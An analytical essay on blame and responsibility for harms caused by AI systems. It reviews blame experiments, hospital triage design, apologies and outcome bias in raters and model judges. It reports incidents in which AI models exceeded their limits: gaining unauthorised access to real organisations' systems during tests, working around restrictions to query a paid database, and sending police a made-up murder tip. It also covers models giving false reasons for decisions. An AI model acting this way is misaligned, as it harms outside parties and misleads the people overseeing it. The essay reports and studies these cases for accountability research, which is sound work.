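Another reply is that someone can be responsible for a harm without being to blame for it. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Kiener argues that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against is answerable in this way.

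If an autonomous lorry killed the child, its engineers, testers and users, and even regulators, might all owe the parents an answer. There would be too many responsible people rather than too few. Their answers would give the parents something that compensation doesn't, but each person might truthfully say "I did my best", which wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a culprit or settle how to divide responsibility. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019) argues that worries about gaps are justified partly because this division often remains unclear even after we know who the key people are.

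According to a summary of the debate by the philosopher Marc Champagne, Søvik thinks robots can't feel but may still be blamed. Whether that is right depends largely on what blame is for. An unfeeling machine can't be a proper target if the purpose is to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve, but criticising a machine that can understand and follow norms might make sense if the purpose is to identify bad conduct and change it. Still, a company can correct an AI without supposing that it deserved anything, so a machine's ability to improve after criticism doesn't prove that it deserves blame.

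### Why public opinion matters anyway

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen tested how people react to Sparrow's case. Their 307 participants in the US, Japan and Germany read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot, either a human or an AI, bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Participants rated how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

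Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI pilot, with differences of d = 0.62 in the US, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany, but the AI's average rating was above the middle of the scale. They also held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human (d = 0.58 to 0.73), though less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb.

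Sparrow wrote that people "typically baulk" at holding a machine morally responsible. These results contradict that claim, but they don't show that machines deserve blame. Participants might have overestimated what the AI could understand, or used the word "responsible" without thinking that the machine deserved anything.

Public opinion on punishment also seems inconsistent. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots but doubted that this would deter wrongdoing or achieve retribution. They were also unwilling to let the machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay a fine. Earlier studies that Danaher cites found that people blamed a robot less when it explained what it was doing and held it less responsible when it looked less human, though neither factor seems relevant to what a robot deserves.

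Still, people's opinions about blame have practical effects. Kraaijeveld describes how people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Danaher warns that people may lose trust in the law if there is repeatedly nobody to punish when they think someone should be punished. Knowing who or what people tend to blame can also help investigators avoid mistakes, such as overlooking a general's role because the AI pilot seems guilty.

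### When one AI's wrongdoing counts against others

People may also use one machine's wrongdoing to judge other machines. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis call this moral spillover in *The AI Double Standard* (2025). Their US participants read about an office assistant that was either a human or an AI. In one version, the assistant deliberately put malicious software on the company's equipment as an excuse for falling behind, and many colleagues got into trouble for poor work. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

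In the first experiment, about 720 people rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In the second, 684 people rated all AIs and all humans. The table gives the average rating, from 1 to 7, of how likely each group was to act immorally.

| Group | After ordinary work | After sabotage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
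| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

One assistant's sabotage lowered people's opinion of similar assistants whether the saboteur was a human or an AI, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the second experiment, an AI's sabotage affected opinions of all AIs, but a human's had no detectable effect on opinions of humanity. The AI's sabotage also reduced moral concern for AIs in general, from 4.28 to 3.65.

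Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, which may arise because people see AIs as more alike than humans. But even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally, although their rating of AIs had changed more. Participants also already knew far more about humans, so one extra example should have affected their opinion of humans less. Someone who applied the same rule of evidence to both groups could have given answers similar to theirs.

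The second experiment also gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked everyone to rate both groups, so we can't tell which change removed the spillover between humans. But these changes applied equally to the human and AI versions, so they don't by themselves explain why spillover remained for AIs.

Whether one machine's wrongdoing is good evidence about other machines depends on what they have in common. Suppose 10% of AI models have a hidden tendency to sabotage 1 task in 100, while the rest sabotage 1 in 10,000. If a copy of one model sabotages a randomly chosen task, the probability that the model has the tendency rises from 10% to about 92%. The chance that another copy will sabotage a task in the same conditions rises from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 110, so people would be right to trust the other copies much less.

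For an unrelated model, the probability should stay at 10%. But models from different companies may share training data or methods. If there were an even chance that this gave both models the same tendency, the probability for the second model would be about 51%.

Copies of one model can also behave differently if companies give them different instructions, tools or permissions. If Ezal sabotaged the equipment because its employer had told it to avoid work by any means, copies without that instruction might be safe, but an unrelated model given the same instruction might sabotage equipment too.

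## Designing and explaining behaviour that people will judge

Much of how people will judge a machine depends on decisions its builders make before anything goes wrong. They choose which norm the machine follows, how to describe it and how much power to give a human overseer. Their explanation after a harmful act also matters, but it can't change how much time the overseer had to react or whether anyone had a good reason for the act.

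Take a hospital that installs an AI system to decide how soon each emergency patient sees a doctor.

### Choosing the norm

When two patients need the only free doctor, the system needs a rule for choosing between them. Chen and Xie found that people may give different answers about what a human should do, what a machine should do and what designers should program. The hospital can instead leave the choice to a nurse.

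| Norm | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| What people expect of a nurse | Staff already know it and can tell when the machine breaks it | It includes allowances for human limits, which people may not extend to a machine |
| What people expect of a machine | It is closest to how people will react to the machine itself | The expectation changes with the situation, from saving the most lives in a mine to putting fairness first when drugs are scarce |
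| What people think designers should program | It matches the choice the hospital is making | Support for the rule that saves the most lives may be lower |
| A nurse decides | Someone who can give reasons makes the disputed decisions | It takes staff time and delays urgent cases |

The law and medical ethics will rule out some options whatever people prefer. To choose among the rest, the best place to start is the norm people apply to designers, because the hospital is setting a standing rule and patients will know that someone set it. If people give much the same answer about nurses, machines and designers, the choice is easy. If the answers differ, the hospital could pass those cases to a nurse when there is time, and otherwise publish the rule along with the main objection to it.

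Passing cases on to a nurse soon takes up a lot of time. If 200 patients arrive in a ten-hour shift and each decision takes the nurse four minutes, passing on 5% of cases takes 40 minutes and passing on 25% takes more than three hours.

Doing nothing isn't a safe default either. People tend to blame a robot more than a human for failing to act in a dilemma, and a system that stops when two patients are equally urgent still leaves one of them waiting.

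When the team chooses the norm, it should record its reasons and the alternatives it rejected. If a patient later dies, the hospital can show that it had those reasons before the death.

### Describing the machine honestly

In the experiments on perceived mind, people blamed a machine more when it had a name or hobbies, or was described as "autonomous". In one of these experiments, the company's share of responsibility fell as the AI's rose. A company could therefore try to protect itself by giving its product a human name and calling it an independent colleague.

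A company could also call its product "only a tool", which would make the nurse look responsible for whatever the product does. It could even switch between descriptions to suit itself, advertising an autonomous colleague and then telling an injured patient that the nurse should have checked the tool. One way to prevent this is to write a single description before release and use it in advertisements, staff training and accident reports.

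Giving an AI system a name does little harm if patients know that they are dealing with an AI and the company doesn't use the name to avoid blame when something goes wrong. Invented hobbies are misleading because they suggest a life and a mind that the system doesn't have. A system can be presented honestly and still have a friendly voice, which may make it easier for patients to use.

Autonomy is the freedom to choose goals or means without another's direction, so a truthful account has to state who chooses what. For the hospital's system, it might read:

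> The system assigns each patient one of three urgency levels. The hospital chose the levels and decided that patients in greater danger go first. The system learned from past records how much weight to give each symptom. It has no access to the software for discharging patients or ordering treatment. A nurse can change any patient's level but reviews only the cases that the system flags. In tests, the system missed 3 in 100 heart attacks in men and 6 in 100 in women.

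The description separates the goal, which the hospital set, from the means, which the system partly chose. It also gives the limits on what the system can do, who can correct it and where it is known to fail. Calling the system "autonomous" would add nothing to this. The software enforces the limit on discharging patients. If the hospital had only instructed the system not to discharge anyone, the description should say so, because a system with the necessary access might discharge patients anyway.

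Describing a machine honestly may lead people to blame the company more. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, participants who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their judgment of an AI tended to blame the AI less. In one of the studies, they also blamed the developer and user more. The researchers didn't assign participants to think about the people behind the machine, so this doesn't show that a plainer description would shift blame to the company. If it did, people would be assigning blame based on who made the decisions, which is better than basing it on a made-up personality.

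### Giving the overseer time, information and power

The hospital's nurse is likely to get a large share of the blame for a mistake. People held loan officers more responsible when their teammate was an AI, and they blamed supervising drivers even for crashes that the drivers couldn't reasonably have avoided. In the Path Model, blame requires the ability to prevent a mistake as well as the duty to prevent it. The nurse may have the duty because of a job title, but will have the ability only if the work is designed to allow it.

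Time is the easiest part to check. If a proper review takes four minutes, reviewing all 200 patients would take more than 13 hours, which is longer than the shift. A nurse who can spare a quarter of the shift has 150 minutes, enough for 37 patients. If the system places 4 of the 200 at the wrong level and the nurse reviews 37 at random, the nurse will see fewer than one of those mistakes on average (37/200 × 4 = 0.74). Blaming the nurse for missing the rest would assume the nurse had time to find them, which the hospital did not provide.

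Flagging doubtful cases could help a great deal. If the 37 flagged patients included three of the four mistakes, the nurse would have a fair chance to correct them. The hospital would still be responsible for the mistake that the system didn't flag.

The nurse also needs to see the symptoms and any missing test results, because a nurse who sees only "non-critical" has no reason to doubt the system. The nurse must be able to change a patient's level without asking a manager or being penalised for slowing the queue. The hospital can test these arrangements by adding simulated patients with known mistakes in their assigned levels. If trained nurses catch only a few of the mistakes, the hospital should change the job before relying on the nurse as a safeguard.

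Human review becomes even less realistic when a machine produces millions of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts of its AI model Claude's activity for signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude itself then reviewed. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would have needed about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work.

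An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of tests with internet access, including one of the four incidents. Nobody could fairly blame an employee for failing to read so many transcripts. Responsibility lies with whoever decided how to search them and whether to connect the tests to the internet.

### Four kinds of answer after a harmful act

Suppose the hospital's system classifies a woman with early signs of a heart attack as non-critical, and she dies in the waiting room. The hospital might respond in several ways.

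| Answer | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation | This is how it happened | "The system gave her a low level because she had no earlier heart problems." |
| Justification | The decision was right, given the reasons for it | "The only free doctor was treating someone in greater danger." |
| Excuse | The result was bad, but we couldn't have known or prevented it | "A faulty monitor, which had passed its inspection that morning, reported a normal heart rate." |
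| Apology | It was wrong, and we were at fault | "We should have tested the system on women's symptoms. We are sorry that we didn't." |

The same statement can describe a decision or defend it. The hospital may say "She had no earlier heart problems" only to describe what the system did, but a listener may take it as a claim that the decision was reasonable, so the hospital should make clear which it means. A justification also needs different evidence from an excuse. To justify its decision, the hospital has to show that the other patient really was in greater danger, whereas an excuse requires showing that nobody could reasonably have detected the fault.

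Malle and Phillips reported in 2023 that a robot's justifications reduced people's moral criticism and preserved their trust, but its explanations did not. This fits the Path Model, because a justification gives a good reason for the action, while a causal explanation may only confirm that the robot did it.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* tested explanations from AI systems. In the first study, 209 US participants read that a company's AI had rejected Taylor for a job as a software developer. The AI gave no explanation, said that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, or said that it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated blame for the AI, its developer and the company using it.

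In the second study, 406 participants read about a patient named Taylor, who had had nausea and discomfort in her left arm for three days. A hospital's AI classified her as non-critical. Depending on the version, the AI's output included no reason, a note that she had no pre-existing conditions, or a statement that the classification was because she was a woman. After an eight-hour wait, Taylor either saw a doctor and received medication or died of a heart attack.

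The table shows the percentage of the variation in blame explained by each difference between the stories. The figures for the second study exclude the effect of the other difference.

| Difference between the stories | AI | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, job application | 1 | 17 | 8 |
| Explanation, hospital | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Whether Taylor died | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The content of the explanation mattered far more than whether the AI gave one. Participants blamed the developer and the company more when the explanation gave Taylor's gender as the reason for rejecting her. But they didn't blame anyone detectably less when it cited her lack of experience than when there was no explanation. Engineers who add an explanation feature shouldn't expect it to protect the AI, its maker or its owner from blame.

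The study could have missed a modest benefit because the researchers planned for about 67 people per version, too few to detect a small effect reliably. An earlier study they cite found that people blamed users less when a machine explained its mistake.

The result also doesn't fit well with Malle and Phillips's finding, because lack of experience would normally justify rejecting someone, not just explain what caused the rejection. Perhaps participants doubted the reason was true, or didn't think the rejection needed a justification. An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving the same reason with and without proof.

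In the hospital story, the explanation most affected how much people blamed the developer, while Taylor's death most affected how much they blamed the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. A developer can influence the grounds for an AI's decisions, and a hospital can choose whether to use the AI on patients. Participants also assigned the duty to ensure a correct decision more to the developer (4.4 out of 6) and the hospital (4.7) than to the AI (3.3). An answer that comes only from the machine would leave out the parties people most expect to prevent mistakes.

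Some people don't accept that a machine can be blamed. In a third study, with the remaining 538 participants, an attempt to change how autonomous the AI seemed failed. Participants' comments suggested that their general view of machines mattered most. Those who thought an AI could deserve blame gave it about as much as they gave the humans. No wording of an explanation is likely to satisfy both them and the people who think a machine can't be blamed.

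### Apologies and promises

Most experiments on machines' apologies measure trust, not blame. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes their results as mixed and suggests that they may depend on timing, the type and severity of the failure, and how often the robot has failed.

Accepting fault seems to repair trust better than denying it. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which proposes a system for repairing robots' failures, people trusted a robot more when it apologised and attributed the failure to itself than when it denied fault. In some conditions, a denial was worse than no response. Promises are risky too, because trust fell more after a robot broke a promise than after it had offered a simpler response.

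Apologies also become less effective with repetition. *When Robots Say No* (2025) discusses experiments by Esterwood and Robert that tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations after a robot had made several mistakes. None fully restored trust. This may be sensible, because repeated apologies for the same mistake are good evidence that the fault hasn't been fixed.

Timing may matter as much as wording. *When Robots Say No* describes a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it had tried to repair their trust after its mistake rather than during it. This suggests the hospital should tell a waiting patient about a problem while there is still time to act, even before anyone knows the cause.

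These experiments mostly involved robots, and people may react differently to an apology from a chatbot that can write one in any style on request. If the machine still has the fault, an apology that persuades patients to rely on it makes them less safe, so the hospital should measure whether their trust matches the system's performance rather than simply try to restore trust. The hospital or the developer should make the apology, because the machine cannot pay compensation or change how it is tested. Each can then say what it did wrong and what it has changed.

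### When the stated reason is not the real one

A language model can write a convincing reason for a decision even if something else produced it. If the hiring AI rejected Taylor because she was a woman but cited her lack of experience, the false reason would probably protect the developer and the company from blame. Participants in the first study blamed both considerably less when the AI cited experience than when it admitted discriminating. A company could benefit from this without telling the AI to lie if it never checked whether the AI's explanations were true.

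A company can test an explanation such as lack of experience by changing one other fact in the application and seeing whether the decision changes. Suppose the company submits 1,000 applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The AI accepts 240 with either name and another 60 only with the man's. Lack of experience can't explain why the AI rejected those 60 with a woman's name, because the experience was the same in each pair.

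But gender made the difference in only 60 of the 760 rejections with a woman's name, or about 8%. The other 700 applications would have been rejected with either name. The average shows that the system discriminates, but not whether it discriminated against Taylor. To tell her why the AI rejected her, the company has to test her own application.

Anthropic tested an excuse for its own model in a similar way. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Their instructions described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Ignorance would be a good excuse for a human in that position. But when Anthropic changed one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility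 of real harm.

The false instruction therefore doesn't fully excuse what the model did in that case. The test isn't decisive, because the model may still have doubted that the situation was real, and one edited transcript can't show what happened in the others. Anthropic also reports, in the models' favour, that they kept to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide evidence. A fair account would include the excuse, the test result and these facts.

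Asking a model why it did something is a reasonable way to start an investigation, but its answer is only a hypothesis. If nobody has tested the answer, the company should say so. People who later learn that a stated reason was false may blame the company for misleading them as well as for the original harm.

### Writing the account: a false tip to the police

In July 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed the incident in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) without naming the police department, and the police gave further details. The account below draws mainly on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic and the police at length, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*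 (2026).

On 18 July 2026, an automated test run by Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In the test, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 opened randomly selected web pages, invented example tasks for them and carried out those tasks. On PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, the model submitted a tip form with the name and contact fields left empty. The message read as if it came from a witness who remembered "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, but the website contained no description of the killer. The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators, and the police saw no sign of a breach of their systems. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms. Anthropic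 could have prevented the tip by blocking form submissions or by running the test on copies of websites, and clearer instructions might also have prevented it. The police had no warning of the test and could have done little without making it harder for real witnesses to send anonymous tips. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its report on 9 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

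The account begins with the company's test because Anthropic chose to run it on live websites. ABC News' headline, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), is also accurate, but it makes the model the subject and draws attention away from that choice. "Claude lied to the police" would imply an intention to deceive, which nobody has established. "A mistake occurred" would leave out both the model and the company. Such differences may affect how people judge the incident. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, a pattern of judgments reversed after the researchers removed descriptions of the agents' thoughts, though they also clarified their question about responsibility, which may have contributed.

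The account also leaves out "persistence", Anthropic's term for a model working around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Anthropic used the term to explain most of the incidents in its report. Persistence fits another case well, in which Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee. It doesn't fit the tip, because the instructions didn't forbid submitting forms and the model had no restriction to work around. Readers who saw only the general explanation could easily misunderstand what happened in Philadelphia.

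Anthropic explained the tip differently, writing that Claude appeared to be producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though this view might change with further analysis. This is partly an excuse, because it denies a bad intention. The empty contact fields are consistent with it, but someone lying anonymously would leave them empty too. Anthropic could test the explanation by repeating the task on a copy of the page with a notice that detectives read every message. If the model still submitted invented tips, the explanation would look much weaker.

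The gap in the instructions does little to excuse the company. A human tester with the same list of forbidden actions would almost certainly have known not to send the police a false lead. If a model can't be relied on to know this, its developers have to block the action or keep the model away from real forms. The Korean summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures. But unclear tasks also come up in everyday use, so the company plans to rely on training and automatic filters as well.

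Most of the delay came from a failure of monitoring, as Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip. It took another 9 days to tell the police because of a decision about how much to check first. Better monitoring could have saved more than two months, while a faster decision would have saved about a week. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) also gives 7 October as the date of notification, but a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police met with Anthropic on the 8th, which may explain the difference.

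Anthropic described the incidents in its report as having "minimal real-world impact". That fairly describes what happened to the tip, but a more convincing message could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. Fortune reports that the police also pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. An account of an incident should separate the actual harm from the possible harm, because an incident can be harmless by luck.

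An apology from Anthropic should cover its own decision to run the test on live websites without blocking forms, and its failure to notice the result for ten weeks. It shouldn't promise that no model will ever do this again. Anthropic has made the narrower claim, which outsiders could check, that its new tools blocked all of the described cases when it tested them. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, quoted in Bot Mutiny, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. The police, for example, could confirm when the tip arrived and when they heard about it, but only someone with access to Anthropic's records could confirm what the model had been told.

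## Evaluating a machine's conduct without distorting the verdict

Someone still has to judge an incident after it has been accurately described. AI companies pay people to rate their systems' behaviour, appoint reviewers when something goes wrong, and use language models to grade other models. Mistaken judgments here can do more damage than a newspaper reader's mistaken opinion, because companies use them to choose between systems and train new ones.

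### When a rater rewards luck

Suppose two vaccine warehouses use the same AI system to watch their freezers at night. A temperature alarm goes off at each. The system can call a technician for $200 or silence the alarm. Its records show that nine in ten such alarms come from a faulty sensor and one in ten from a failing freezer, which would ruin $80,000 of vaccine. Both copies of the system silence the alarm. Nothing happens at the first warehouse, where the sensor was faulty, but the vaccine spoils at the second because the freezer was failing.

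The two decisions were equally bad, since each accepted an expected loss of $8,000 to save $200. But a rater who looks only at results might give the first copy 9 out of 10 for avoiding a needless visit and the second copy 1. Silencing would then average 8.2 over many alarms. If the same rater gives 8 for calling the technician, because most visits are unnecessary, the system that risks the vaccine gets the higher score.

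Results are still useful evidence. A rater who counted the real costs over enough alarms would find silencing 40 times as expensive as calling. But the rater can't show on a ten-point scale that the ruined vaccine costs 400 times as much as a visit, and someone who reviewed only ten silenced alarms would have a 35% chance of seeing no harm.

Psychologists call this outcome bias, and Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with stories about medical decisions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated one in which a physician decides to go ahead with a heart operation and the patient either recovers or dies. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 1.66 on average when the patient recovered and 0.88 when the patient died. The story also gave the risk of death as either 8% or 2%. If the outcomes and risks are paired in the order printed, the patient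 who died had the 2% risk, so the gap understates the bias.

Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists among their known faults a tendency to overlook reasoning errors when the final result is correct.

### From a rating to a training signal

Stuart and Kneer feared that blaming a robot less after harm could teach it to take more risks. Suppose raters give a system 5 points of blame for a risky act if it does no harm and 4 points if it does, and the developer trains the system to minimise blame. An act with a 10% risk of harm would receive an average of 4.9 points, while one with a 50% risk would receive 4.5, so training would favour the more dangerous act. If a safe alternative received no blame, training would favour that instead. The distortion therefore matters most when every option carries some risk.

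Ordinary outcome bias has the opposite effect. If raters give 2 points of blame when nothing happens and 8 when someone is hurt, an act with a 10% chance of hurting someone averages 2.6 and an act with a 50% chance averages 5, so training favours the safer act. However, with only a few ratings, one unlucky result can make a sound decision look like a mistake.

Stuart and Kneer did not test their concern, and no one seems to have published an experiment training a system on people's blame and then measuring whether it took more risks.

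The nearest test examines a different way that a chance result can affect later behaviour. Some AI agents write a lesson after each task and read it before the next one. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) invented 256 tasks that an agent could do with either of two tools, one more reliable than the other. In each task, an earlier run had used one tool and succeeded or failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a new session of the same model, which could see both tools' full records, chose a tool for the next run.

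When the better tool had failed by chance, the eleven models tested chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki found no comparable effect when the worse tool had succeeded by luck, though the test doesn't rule out some harm in that case. The effect of the failure lesson was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, and small at most in the five from Anthropic and OpenAI.

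Part of this response may have been reasonable. The effect was about four times as large when the record didn't say that failures were independent, in which case a recent failure could be a sign of a continuing fault.

Nakayashiki also added an instruction to judge the decision only on what was known before the outcome, which reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, reduced them to 3.1%. Warning a judge about outcome bias reduces it but doesn't remove it, which is a reason to withhold the outcome instead.

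### Language models as judges of humans and machines

A language model could also apply a double standard. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, treating each new chat as a separate participant. Their first study repeated a Chinese experiment about a partly automated car that kills a pedestrian, in which either the driver or the automated system causes the crash. They ran about 90 chats with each model for each version.

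The third study used a new story so the models could not repeat answers from their training data. A car suddenly changes lanes, and a supermarket's driver, or its fully automated vehicle, swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian. The table gives average blame on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Study and rater | Human driver | Machine and its manufacturer | Gap | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
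| First, people | 7.42 | 7.92 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| First, GPT-4 | 8.30 | 9.01 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Third, people | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| Third, GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| Third, GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 | 3.05 |

GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference in blame in the first study (d = −0.24). Chu and colleagues therefore describe the bias as consistent only in GPT-4, although GPT-3.5 also blamed the machine more in the third study.

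The effect sizes exaggerate the models' bias. Repeated chats with one model vary much less than answers from different people, which inflates d. In the first study, GPT-4's gap was about 1.4 times as large as people's in points but nearly four times as large in d.

The comparison is also flawed because the questions in one version were about the driver alone, while those in the other were about the automated system and its manufacturer together, so some of the extra blame may have been for the company. The second study reused four accident stories from *How Humans Judge Machines*, with questions about the car alone. GPT-4 rated the car's action as slightly more harmful and less morally right than the human's, by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it rated the car's action as less intentional, and in two of the four stories it rated the car as less responsible.

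These results describe models that companies have since replaced. Nobody seems to have repeated the driving experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, and research on trust suggests that such biases can change quickly. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which eight models rated how much they trusted human experts and algorithms with various tasks. Every model rated the experts higher, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. But when the models saw both track records and had to bet on either the expert or the algorithm, most were better at recognising the stronger record if it belonged to the algorithm.

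Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. The average gap in trust had almost disappeared, the models rated the algorithm higher more often than before, and they bet more accurately. *Human aversion?* (2025) had already found that an AI agent penalised human prediction errors more severely than an algorithm's, the opposite of how GPT-4 treated drivers. A company that uses a language model as a judge therefore has to test that model on the question the model will be asked, and again after each update.

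### What labels do

People's blind ratings can differ from what they say they expect of machines. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 286 US adults compared ten pairs of short explanations of why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. University students had written one explanation in each pair, and GPT-4 had written the other. The participants did not know this, and only seven guessed that an AI had written any of the explanations.

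Participants agreed with GPT-4 more often than with the students, by about two pairs in ten on average, and rated it more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent. Yet they later said they were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice.

After learning that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, 80% of participants identified the computer's explanation more than half the time. GPT-4's explanations were about a quarter longer, and many participants said that length and word choice gave them away. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the preference for GPT-4's explanations to style. An author's style can therefore still sway raters after the author's name is removed.

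Aharoni and colleagues never varied the label, so their experiment can't show how labels affect people's judgments. Other researchers have put different labels on the same text. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated advice from ChatGPT as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when they knew its source than when they thought another online worker had written it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated medical advice as more empathic and more reliable when the label named a human author instead of an AI (d = 0.27 and 0.28). They rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI no higher than advice labelled as AI.

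But *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that political messages changed people's views about as much with an AI label as with a human one, even though 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Labels may affect what people say about a text more than whether it persuades them. This explanation is uncertain because medical advice and political messages also differ in other ways.

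Authorship labels also influence language models. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that both people and AI models favoured writing attributed to humans, and the models still did so when the labels said only "AI-authored" or "Human-authored". In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), naming a person or a language model as the author changed agreement scores by less than one percentage point on average, lowering them for some models and raising them for another. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling a model that work was its own, or another's, was enough to shift its scores.

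These experiments all concern advice, opinions or writing rather than harmful acts. For harmful acts, the evidence that labels matter comes from vignettes, and the effect of a label on blame depends on the story.

### Reviewing the spoiled vaccine

The warehouse company can use these findings when it investigates the loss. Suppose it asks eight employees from other sites to review the decision separately, without discussing it.

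The reviewers first read an account that calls the system "the night controller" without revealing whether it is a person. The label experiments support this precaution only indirectly, but it takes little effort. To check whether it worked, the company asks the reviewers at the end to guess what the controller was. Five of the eight guess an AI, about what chance would produce. If all eight had done so, the company could not have treated the ratings as blind. The account should keep any fact that affects what the controller could have known or done, even if that fact reveals what the controller was.

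The account stops at the moment the controller silences the alarm. The reviewers rate how bad the decision was from 0 to 10, and the company locks their ratings before telling them about the vaccine. Their average rises from 6.0 to 8.0 after they learn the result, so the loss would have added two points to the verdict. The evidence for this precaution is stronger than for hiding the agent, because experiments have varied the outcome directly. The reviewers may guess that a review means something went wrong, so the company should also include alarms that ended harmlessly. If the reviewers give higher first ratings to the decisions that ended badly, even when the risks were the same, the account is probably revealing the result.

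The account of the first warehouse would be identical up to the moment of the decision, so its copy of the system gets the same 6.0. A company that reviewed only its losses would have left that copy unchanged.

The reviewers also score the harm the controller should have expected (8 out of 10), the information it had (9), whether it had a better alternative (9) and how much control it had over the decision (5). The score for control is low because the company had told the controller to keep visits below two a month. Separate scores show which fact a harsh verdict depends on. In the driving experiment by Stojilović and colleagues, the gap in blame between humans and machines disappeared once participants learned such facts.

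Language models also need separate questions when they do the judging. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models judged patients about as responsible for their harmful habits as people did, but were less likely to say the patients were at fault for their illness. If the four scores rise and fall together across many cases, the reviewers are probably recording one general impression four times. The company could then have different people score each fact.

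Next, the reviewers rate each party's blame from 0 to 100, giving the controller 55, the company 75, the system's developer 30 and the technician 5. A rating of the machine can't replace ratings of the others. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes an earlier experiment in which people attributed more wrongness to an AI when a story described a moral violation, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. To test whether the list of parties affects the ratings, the company can ask another panel to rate only the controller. If that panel gives it 80 instead of 55, some of the blame was probably meant for parties the panel could not rate.

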